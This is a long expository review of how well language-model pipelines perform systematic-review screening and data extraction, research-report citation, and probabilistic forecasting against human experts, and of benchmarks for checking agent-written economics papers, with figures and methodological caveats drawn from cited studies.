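Recall, which reviewers usually call "sensitivity", is the share of relevant records that the screener correctly keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it correctly rejects. If a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, a screener with 95% sensitivity misses five relevant studies and one with 99% sensitivity misses one. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, since even a screener that rejected every record would be 99% accurate.

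False alarms do less harm than missed studies, because the next stage can still reject an irrelevant record but can't recover a relevant one that screening has excluded. Of the 9,900 irrelevant records, 198 get through with 98% specificity and 990 with 90%, and reading them takes time. Missed studies also add up, so two rounds of screening with 95% sensitivity each would leave only about 90 of the 100 relevant studies.

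High sensitivity is hard to prove with small reviews. If a review has 20 eligible studies, a screener with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 36% chance of finding them all. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports sensitivity of 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1 on five reviews, which had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. With so few studies, the perfect scores could be partly due to chance.

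### otto-SR compared with graduate researchers

Cao, Arora and colleagues tested a workflow called otto-SR in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The user uploads the records from a search. Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the papers to text, GPT-4.1 screens them and o3-mini extracts the data, according to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. For comparison, graduate-level researchers did the same screening and extraction in the traditional way, with two people on each task.

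| Measure | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In the example with 10,000 records, otto-SR would miss about three relevant studies and the human screeners about 18, and each would wrongly include roughly 200 irrelevant records. The correct answers for screening were the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers. For extraction, adjudicators decided the correct answers without knowing the source of each candidate answer.

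otto-SR also assessed the risk of bias in 345 studies, without a human comparison. Its agreement with the reference judgments was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard checklists and 0.74 on a third, where 1 is perfect. Other tests of this stage have gone much worse. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* cites one in which ChatGPT-4o matched reviewers' overall judgment only 50.7% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and experienced people often disagree about bias too.

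The researchers also used otto-SR to redo and update 12 published Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records in total. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. In the new meta-analyses, two results became statistically significant and one lost significance.

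The project's web page calls this "superhuman performance" and says the work took two days. But Cao and colleagues report that two people reviewed all the discrepancies and verified the screening and extraction before the final meta-analyses. The changed conclusions are therefore evidence for a workflow that includes human review. The extra studies also cast some doubt on the first test, because if published reviews miss eligible studies, their decisions are an imperfect standard for scoring the workflow.

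### How strong the human comparison was

The pairs of graduates in the screening test found only 81.7% of eligible studies, which is surprisingly low for pairs. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected three earlier studies in which pairs missed at most about 1% of eligible studies, while single reviewers had sensitivities of 47% to 90%, a range that includes the graduates' result. One possible reason is that the graduates had to apply rules written by someone else. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* points out that a review's own authors have an advantage in such tests, because they know the subject and their decisions define the right answers. otto-SR may well screen better than outsiders without screening better than the team that designed the review.

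Outside researchers can't easily settle this. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a similar pipeline, says that the otto-SR study used a language model as a judge and did not report costs.

Results from similar workflows vary widely. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme on medical reviews in which sensitivity on abstracts ranged from 89% to 98%. At the full-text stage, sensitivity was at least 99% but specificity was only 6% to 22%, because the developers had tuned the system to keep almost everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models run locally found only 67.5% and 80% of the relevant records.

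In nearly all these tests, developers may have adjusted their prompts until they worked on the test material. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies with 440 separate tasks. For all but one of the tasks (99.8%), the original researchers did not report setting the test material aside before refining the prompts.

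Cochrane has begun a more independent trial, CESAR, partly because, as Knowledgespeak reports, many existing evaluations come from the tools' own developers. According to slides published by the National Academies, Cochrane plans to randomly assign tools to 10 to 15 updates of its reviews and compare conventional, partly automated and fully automated work. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and Cochrane was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026.

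### Two independent passes

Pairs of human screeners do well because they tend to miss different studies. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested whether a model can replace one of the two screeners. The review covered the social meaning of gaze, a topic where keywords help little because many papers that use eye tracking are unrelated to it.

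The review lead screened 1,131 records, and four trained students split the same records among themselves. GPT-5.4 screened the records twice, in files of about 100. Each of these four passes found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that turned out to be eligible. The researchers then combined passes in pairs, keeping a record if either pass had kept it. The table also shows how many studies both passes would have missed if their errors had been unrelated, calculated from their separate miss rates.

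| Pair | Eligible studies found | Missed by both | Expected if unrelated | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and students | 98.1% | 6 | 10 | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 9 | 9 | 648 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 20 | 10 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 87.3% | 40 | 9 | 548 |

The number of studies that both GPT-5.4 runs missed was over four times what would be expected if their errors were independent. A second run of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a second reader, even though the two runs disagreed on 94 records. Pairing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 raised the share of studies found to 93.4%, but left 820 records for someone to read in full.

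The result for the lead and GPT-5.4 is probably too favourable. The lead alone decided which studies were eligible after reading the full papers, so the answer key reflects the lead's interpretation of the rules. The figure for the students and GPT-5.4 may be closer to what a typical reviewer would achieve with a model. All the percentages are also somewhat too high, because nobody read the full text of records that the lead, the students, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had all rejected.

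Many teams ask a person to decide only where two passes disagree. How much this helps depends on how many errors the passes share. Perfect decisions on the 94 disagreements between the GPT-5.4 runs would have recovered the 29 eligible studies that only one run rejected, but not the 40 that both rejected. The lead and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 326 records, more than three times as many, but only nine eligible studies were rejected by both.

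Dividing the records into smaller files affected the results more than rerunning the model did. When GPT-5.4 received all 1,131 records in one file, it found only 66.8% of the eligible studies. Figalová and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the cause, but the drop fits the trouble models have with long contexts. The lead reviewer spent almost 20 hours on screening, while each GPT-5.4 run with smaller files took a person roughly 12 to 24 minutes.

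### Checking extracted data

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) notes that Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. It takes less work to have a model extract the data and a person check it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human-only extraction during six real reviews, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies. Accuracy was 91.0% with the model and 89.0% without it, and major errors occurred in 2.5% and 2.7% of items, respectively. Using the model also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

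This two-point gain is much smaller than otto-SR's 13-point gain. The data differ, but the people also did much better here (89.0%, compared with 79.7% for otto-SR), so a model's advantage depends heavily on the people it is compared with. The time saved is a more convincing benefit than the two-point gain.

In both arms of the comparison, the most common error was a missed item. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that several models also left out important data, though what they extracted was usually right. Task-specific prompts raised recall by up to 15%. In the two-year programme on medical reviews, extraction was less complete for findings that were not statistically significant. If the findings a workflow misses are mostly of this kind, the synthesis will make a treatment look more effective than it is, even if every number in the table is correct.

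Asking the model to reflect on its answer helps a little. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, this reflection step raised ChatGPT-4o's share of error-free background items from 81.6% to 85.0%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 92.4% to 93.5%. These models are old, and in mid-2026 researchers were still planning to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 can reliably find its own extraction errors.

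Another check is to make the model quote its evidence. *ReviewPilot* (2026) attaches excerpts from the source to extracted values, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant passage. A program can also search the paper for the quoted words, which catches invented quotations with almost no extra work. A person still has to read the passage, because a correct quotation can describe the placebo group when the value should come from the treatment group. Quotations also do little to catch missed items, because an answer of "not reported" has no passage to quote. Someone has to search the paper again to check that answer.

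### Whether sources exist and support the report

Research agents that answer open questions are subject to fewer rules than systematic reviews. They search for sources, read them and write a report with citations, and the user usually sees only the report.

Early chatbots often made up their sources. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) tested whether three of them could find the studies for 11 reviews of shoulder injuries. GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. An agent that searches the web has less need to invent sources. A program can also check that a cited web address or title exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that this check still matters because the usual benchmarks leave it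 out.

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. The same paper reports that on DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks score reports differently, so the lower DRACO scores don't show that agents have got worse.

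An unsupported sentence can come from any stage of the workflow. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare sentences in a report with the planner's outline, the researchers' short notes and the system's list of verified sources. If a claim appears in a researcher's note but not in the source, a check is needed at the research stage. If the note is right and the report is wrong, the writer introduced the error.

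A source can fully support a sentence and still be false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted credible-looking documents with false conclusions into the work of several research agents. Other models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but the agents sometimes repeated the false conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A citation check would not have caught these errors, because the cited documents do contain the false conclusions.

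### Why a correct citation does not show that a review is complete

Suppose ten good trials have tested melatonin in shift workers, and four found longer sleep while six found no difference. A report that cites only the four positive trials could describe each one accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. Citation checks would miss this error because they measure precision (whether each cited source exists and supports its sentence), not recall (whether the report includes all the relevant sources).

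Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MetaSyn*. They took published meta-analyses from *Nature*-family journals, put the studies these had used into a collection of 140,585 articles, and asked AI systems to redo the work. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on 86 meta-analyses. GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research are agents that run their own searches, while the single call receives a fixed set of abstracts.

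| System | Listed studies that belong in the review | Required studies that the system listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 76.7% | 30.3% |
| Open Deep Research | 75.6% | 27.2% |
| Single call with 200 articles | 76.5% | 48.4% |
| Single call with only the required studies | 90.7% | 48.0% |

The agents listed about five studies on average, while the reviews had used an average of 19.5 from the collection. Poor search was only part of the reason. The 200 articles in the third row included 91.7% of the required studies, but the single call still left out about half. It did no better when given only articles that belonged in the review. (The 90.7% in that row is below 100% only because eight reports listed no suitable study and scored zero.) Better search did help GPT-Researcher, which listed 48.8% of the required studies when the search tool ranked them first.

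Xie and colleagues also built a workflow with an explicit screening stage. It retrieved 79.3% of the required studies, but the screener accepted only 49.0% of those it screened, so 39.3% reached the final list. A screening stage therefore doesn't guarantee completeness. These systems often worked from abstracts, which don't always contain enough detail to show that a study is eligible, and the published reviews may also contain mistakes. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the loss of half the evidence.

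Access to papers can matter as much as the choice of agent. McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested six AI tools against a review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Five tools together found 57 of the articles, and the best single tool found 42. With access to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

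McGuire then gave three tools all 102 articles. The tools selected all 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in depth, but also 40% to 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it, so at best about a third of their selections were right. Two experts read the tools' summaries without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate. But the summaries offered little insight, and some contained wrong quotations or unsupported claims, or exaggerated the consensus, which is easy to do when part of the evidence is missing.

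A systematic review has an advantage here because the screener logs a decision on every record, so a person can inspect the ones it rejected. However, a random sample of these usually misses the lost studies. In the example with 10,000 records and five lost studies, reading 500 rejected records would have only about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. It is more efficient to collect some studies that experts already know are relevant, leave them out of the prompts, and count how many the workflow finds and keeps.

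## Forecasting pipelines compared with expert forecasters

Forecasts can be graded more reliably than literature reviews, because the event either happens or it doesn't, while reviews are graded against the judgment of experts, who sometimes disagree or miss a study. A forecasting workflow has to find evidence, weigh it and give a probability before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't earn a good score by writing a persuasive report. One outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five, but hundreds of outcomes can distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

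### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

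Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. Someone who answered 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.22, hardly better than always answering 50%.

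Scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance.

### Ten agents, a supervisor and a formula

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 work on the same question independently. Each agent chooses its own searches, uses the results to choose further searches, and returns a probability with its reasoning.

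A supervisor model then reads the ten answers and lists the points on which they differ, such as how often similar events have happened. It searches for evidence on those points, proposes a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the new forecast is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.

The last step corrects for excessive caution. In one example, o3 had to say whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for 50 metres freestyle in a month's time. It calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its final answer to 97% to allow for surprises. The correction, called Platt scaling, pushes such answers away from 50%:

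p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here *p* is the original forecast, *p′* is the adjusted one, and *a* controls how far the adjustment moves the forecast away from 50%. Alur and colleagues used *a* = √3, or about 1.73. For a forecast of 80%, 0.8 to the power 1.73 is 0.679 and 0.2 to the power 1.73 is 0.062, so the adjusted forecast is 0.679/(0.679 + 0.062), or about 92%. A forecast of 97% becomes 99.8%, and a forecast of 50% does not change.

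Moving a forecast from 80% to 92% lowers the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.007 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.64 to 0.84 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events that the system rates at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The formula therefore helps on average only if the model is too cautious, and it makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

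### What each part added

Alur and colleagues tested the parts on FB-7-21, a set of 498 questions from ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this benchmark, which takes some questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others from regularly updated data such as share prices. The human comparison was the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

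| Method | Brier score on FB-7-21 |
|---|---|
| One forecast, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| A model chooses the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A supervisor without search | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor with search | 0.1125 |
| Full system, after calibration | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

When forecasts differ, their average always scores better than they do on average. Suppose two agents forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04 (lower is better), which average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so a gain of 0.0042 means the ten agents' forecasts were typically six or seven percentage points from their average.

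The two methods in which a model only read the ten forecasts did worse than simply averaging them. The models' reasoning showed that they gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor that could search did better than the average, which fits the earlier finding that a check works best when it brings in new evidence. But this supervisor used the average unless it was highly confident, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of this rule.

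There are other reasons to doubt the supervisor's value. Its gain over the plain average was only 0.0015, which is smaller than the gap between the two scores the paper gives for a single forecast (0.1182 in one test and 0.1199 in another). The test of calibration methods starts from 0.1140, the plain average's score, but ends at 0.1076, the full system's score. If that test did start from the plain average, the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts were calibrated. On a harder set of questions called MarketLiquid, the pipeline scored slightly worse with the supervisor (0.1258) than without it (0.1242). Murphy also found a similar supervisor worse than plain averaging on ForecastBench, but that test was preliminary and has no published figures.

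The evidence that search helps is much stronger. The average forecast scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 when agents could plan their own searches (lower is better). A weaker search service with queries fixed in advance scored 0.1217, barely better than no search, which may explain why earlier studies found no benefit.

Calibration moved the pipeline from just behind the superforecasters to just ahead of them. For a fair comparison, Alur and colleagues also applied the formula to the superforecasters' forecasts. The pipeline stayed ahead even when they chose the correction strength that gave the superforecasters their best score. However, when they learned the correction strength from a different benchmark instead of using √3, the pipeline scored 0.1104, almost the same as the uncorrected superforecasters.

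All these margins are small. The pipeline's score is equivalent to missing by 32.8 percentage points on every question, and the superforecasters' score to missing by 33.3. The paper gives a p-value of 0.15 for the difference, so it could easily be due to the choice of questions. On a later set of 602 questions, the pipeline did better, scoring 0.1099 against the superforecasters' 0.1152 (p = 0.09). On 76 questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters did better, scoring 0.0740 against 0.0753. None of these tests accounts for variation between runs of the pipeline, and the scores for the individual parts have no uncertainty estimates. The results are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it.

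### Leaks of later information

Most of these questions had already been settled when the pipeline answered them. A model could have learned the outcomes in training, so Alur and colleagues used one whose training data ended before the questions were asked. The search tool could also return the answers, which was a harder problem.

One search service returned the July 2025 share price of the company Tapestry for a search with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. The page contained a live price display, which a filter based on publication dates can't catch. Wikipedia causes the same problem because the search service returns the current version of an article. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same cutoff returned tournament results from 2025.

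To estimate how common such leaks were, the researchers had a model judge examine the search results, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The judge caught 16 of the 25 results that contained a leak and raised 65 false alarms, giving it a recall of 64% and a precision of 20%. That recall is low for what the paper calls a high-recall detector. Allowing for both kinds of error, the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained later information.

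Even a small share of leaked search results can affect many questions. If leaks were spread randomly, a question that drew on 20 search results would have a 28% chance of including at least one leaked result.

The researchers therefore measured how much the leaks could have changed the score. Without the supervisor and calibration, the system scored 0.1159 in this test. The score rose to 0.1161 when they removed everything the judge had flagged, and to 0.1166 when they instead replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags. They call the 50% replacement a worst case, though it leaves out questions with fewer flags and leaks that the judge missed. Even so, the change of 0.0007 is only a fifth of the pipeline's lead over the superforecasters.

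The risk of leakage is much greater with some models. OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b scored 0.1076 on MarketLiquid, better than the market price itself, which scored 0.1106. An inspection found that 17% of the model's searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. Without the inspection, the leak would have gone unnoticed and the score would have looked like a record.

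Murphy uses several defences to keep out information from after the forecast date. The search engine filters by date, a model removes results that reveal later events, the data tools return nothing dated after the forecast, and the system blocks the websites that announce the outcomes. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet is the only complete protection against leaked answers. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their pipeline on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. The pipeline scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111 (lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. Without search, the pipeline scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time.

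### Parity on ForecastBench

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its conclusion, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable, as de Neufville explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now thinks they are close, but also works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

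Good Judgment, a company whose superforecasters advise paying clients, has the opposite interest. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that many questions are easy to answer from databases, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also argues that AI systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

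Murphy's results partly support the last objection. Murphy compared four leading AI systems with a baseline that used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for the rest. Only Murphy's own system was clearly more accurate than this baseline overall. On market questions alone, its lead over the market price was small enough to be due to chance.

Copying a good market price is sensible when one exists, but it doesn't show how well a pipeline would forecast questions that nobody trades. Alur and colleagues avoided this problem on MarketLiquid by comparing their pipeline's forecasts with the price. The price was more accurate, but a blend that gave the pipeline one third of the weight scored 0.106, slightly better than the price's 0.111. The pipeline had therefore found some information that traders had missed or undervalued.

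### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, avoids leaks by asking about future events, and prevents bots from copying human forecasts by hiding the professionals' answers from them. The bots have an hour and a half to answer each question. The professionals, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, have three days and can discuss the question with each other. Each season, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions and compares the result with the professionals' forecast.

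For an event that happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table combines figures from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
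| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20.03 means that when the professionals gave a 60% chance to what eventually happened, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would typically have given it 59.8%. This is a large improvement in about a year, but most of it appeared between two tournaments, and the four earlier seasons had shown no clear trend.

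The professionals may still be slightly better. The spring result came from 99 questions, and its interval includes a lead of almost five points for the professionals. They also did better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. When forecasters were ranked individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. Four professionals beat every bot in summer.

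### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 scored by a team of the top ten. Metaculus saw the same pattern in spring. The best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots that join as the team grows.

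Metaculus makes this worse by taking the median of the team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, which gives a poor bot as much influence as a good one. Suppose the ten best bots give an event a 90% chance and the other 264 give it between 55% and 75%, with most near 65%. The team's forecast will be about 65%, however good the evidence behind the 90%. If the professionals also said 90% and the event happens, the team scores −33.

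Averaging ten runs works better in the AIA Forecaster because no run is systematically worse than the others. A tournament adds forecasters of different skill levels, many of which share weaknesses. In the spring tournament, 65 of the 173 ranked bots were Metaculus's own, all built on the same short prompt with different models. Adding more bots of this kind can cancel out random errors but not errors from the shared prompt.

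Weak forecasters can still be useful if the system learns how much weight to give each one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench, using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest single model. But each group had about 70 possible pairs, and it's easier to find a winning pair afterwards than to pick one in advance. Adding a third or fourth model did not reliably help.

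### What the scaffold still adds

Better models explain much of the recent improvement, so scaffolds might matter less as models progress. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of base-model progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and expects them to match the best human forecasters by the end of the year. On either estimate, a scaffold's advantage is temporary unless it also improves the next model.

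Metaculus's own bots in its forecasting tournaments use a very simple scaffold. It usually runs one search, asks the model for five forecasts with the same prompt, and combines them. The best of these bots finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. These bots kept the same models all season, while competitors could switch to newer ones. Nine of the ten highest-scoring competitors who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, while the best of the simple bots ran GPT-5.1, so the bots' falling rank reflects the choice of model as well as the scaffold.

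Experiments that hold the model fixed show the workflow's effect more clearly, but the effect depends on the model. In Murphy's system, the agent keeps a structured summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it after every search. Murphy measured the summary's effect with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

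Calibration may also become less useful. Murphy found no clear overall gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A formula that corrects o3's caution could make a better-calibrated model overconfident, so designers should retest the formula whenever they change models.

One recent scaffold, AuditForecast, did improve GPT-5.4's forecasts. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that most forecasting agents collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing how they got it from the evidence. AuditForecast first looks for a suitable mathematical model, such as one based on a share's past price movements, and calculates a starting probability. It then looks for developments that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier.

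The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if the starting probability is 20% (odds of 0.25), a surprise announcement that doubles the odds to 0.5 raises the forecast to 33%. If two developments have a common cause, multiplying for both counts the same evidence twice, so the agent has to merge or drop overlapping developments.

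Cao and colleagues tested the workflow on live questions from two prediction markets in April and May 2026. The ordinary agent in the table also used GPT-5.4 and could search the web.

| Market | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |

On Polymarket, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1270 with AuditForecast, better than GPT-5.4 with the ordinary agent. The benefit varied by subject. On Polymarket, the workflow lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.1599 to 0.1257 for cryptocurrencies, but only from 0.2538 to 0.2517 for sports. Much of the gain may come from the starting calculation, which would explain the difference because price data suit it well.

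Murphy found that a model forecast more accurately when it revised its probability directly than when it estimated how strongly each piece of evidence should change the odds and a formula did the updating. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that their multipliers improved the score in every comparison. The results may differ because AuditForecast first calculates a starting point, so less of the forecast depends on the multipliers. Its written steps also let a person see afterwards whether a bad forecast came from the calculation or from one of the multipliers.

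### Conditional, long-range and vague questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with a clear outcome within a few months, but many decisions depend on other kinds of questions. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how likely unemployment is to fall by December if the central bank cuts interest rates in June. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and believed that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark to measure this.

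Conditional forecasts are slow to test because they can be scored only if the condition is met. If the condition is a central bank rate cut that has a 20% chance of happening, four out of five such forecasts will never be scored.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. A central bank might cut rates because unemployment is already rising, so high unemployment after a cut wouldn't show that the cut caused it. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

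Long-range forecasts are hard to test because the answers take years to arrive. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The MarketLiquid forecasts extended at most about three months ahead. A system that is good at predicting whether a trend will continue until next month could still be poor at predicting when it will end.

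According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Where forecasters share a bias like this, moving their forecasts further from 50% makes them worse. The AIA Forecaster's formula would turn that 5% into 0.6%.

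Vague questions can't be scored until someone makes them precise. A manager who wonders whether AI will disrupt the company's market might get a forecast of whether one competitor's revenue will exceed a certain figure by June. That forecast could be excellent and still not answer the manager's question. Similarly, a proof checked by Lean can establish a different theorem from the one intended.

A single probability may also not be what decision-makers need. De Neufville argues that they need to know why something is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. An AI forecaster can supply all of this quickly, but the Brier score measures only the accuracy of the probability, so a pipeline could match the superforecasters on every benchmark that uses it and still give poor reasons for its forecasts.

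## Research papers written by agents, and the programs that check them

Most research papers report something nobody knew before and, unlike forecasts, are never tested by a later event, so readers have to judge them from their data, code and reasoning. Agents can now write papers faster than people can read them. Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and laws around the world.

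APE ranks its papers in a tournament against published articles from two leading economics journals. According to *Project APE*, a catalogue entry on the project, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judges the matches, and a rating system turns the wins and losses into a ranking. The ranking shows which papers the model picks, but a paper could win even if the regression it reports was never run. Paying economists to review 1,000 papers would cost too much, so the project needs automatic checkers and a way to test how good they are.

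### How well checkers find a known error

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a benchmark for programs that check research papers. It starts from a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which sorts the errors that a policy paper can contain. Someone has to define what an error is before a benchmark can count how many a checker finds. The codebook is at version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising it, as doctors have done with the International Classification of Diseases.

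They give the example of a paper that claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, used a two-way fixed effects regression and found that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. (This kind of regression compares how the outcome changed in places with and without the policy.) A good checker should report any of these claims that are false. It could check the data source against a download log, and the p-value against the regression's output. It's harder to check that the policy caused the change. The method assumes that, without the policy, the places that had it would have changed in the same way as the others, and no file records what would have happened.

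In the main test, each paper contains one known error, and the benchmark scores each checker on recall, the share of these errors it finds. The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July an OpenAI model, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%. The test has covered 80 configurations of models and settings.

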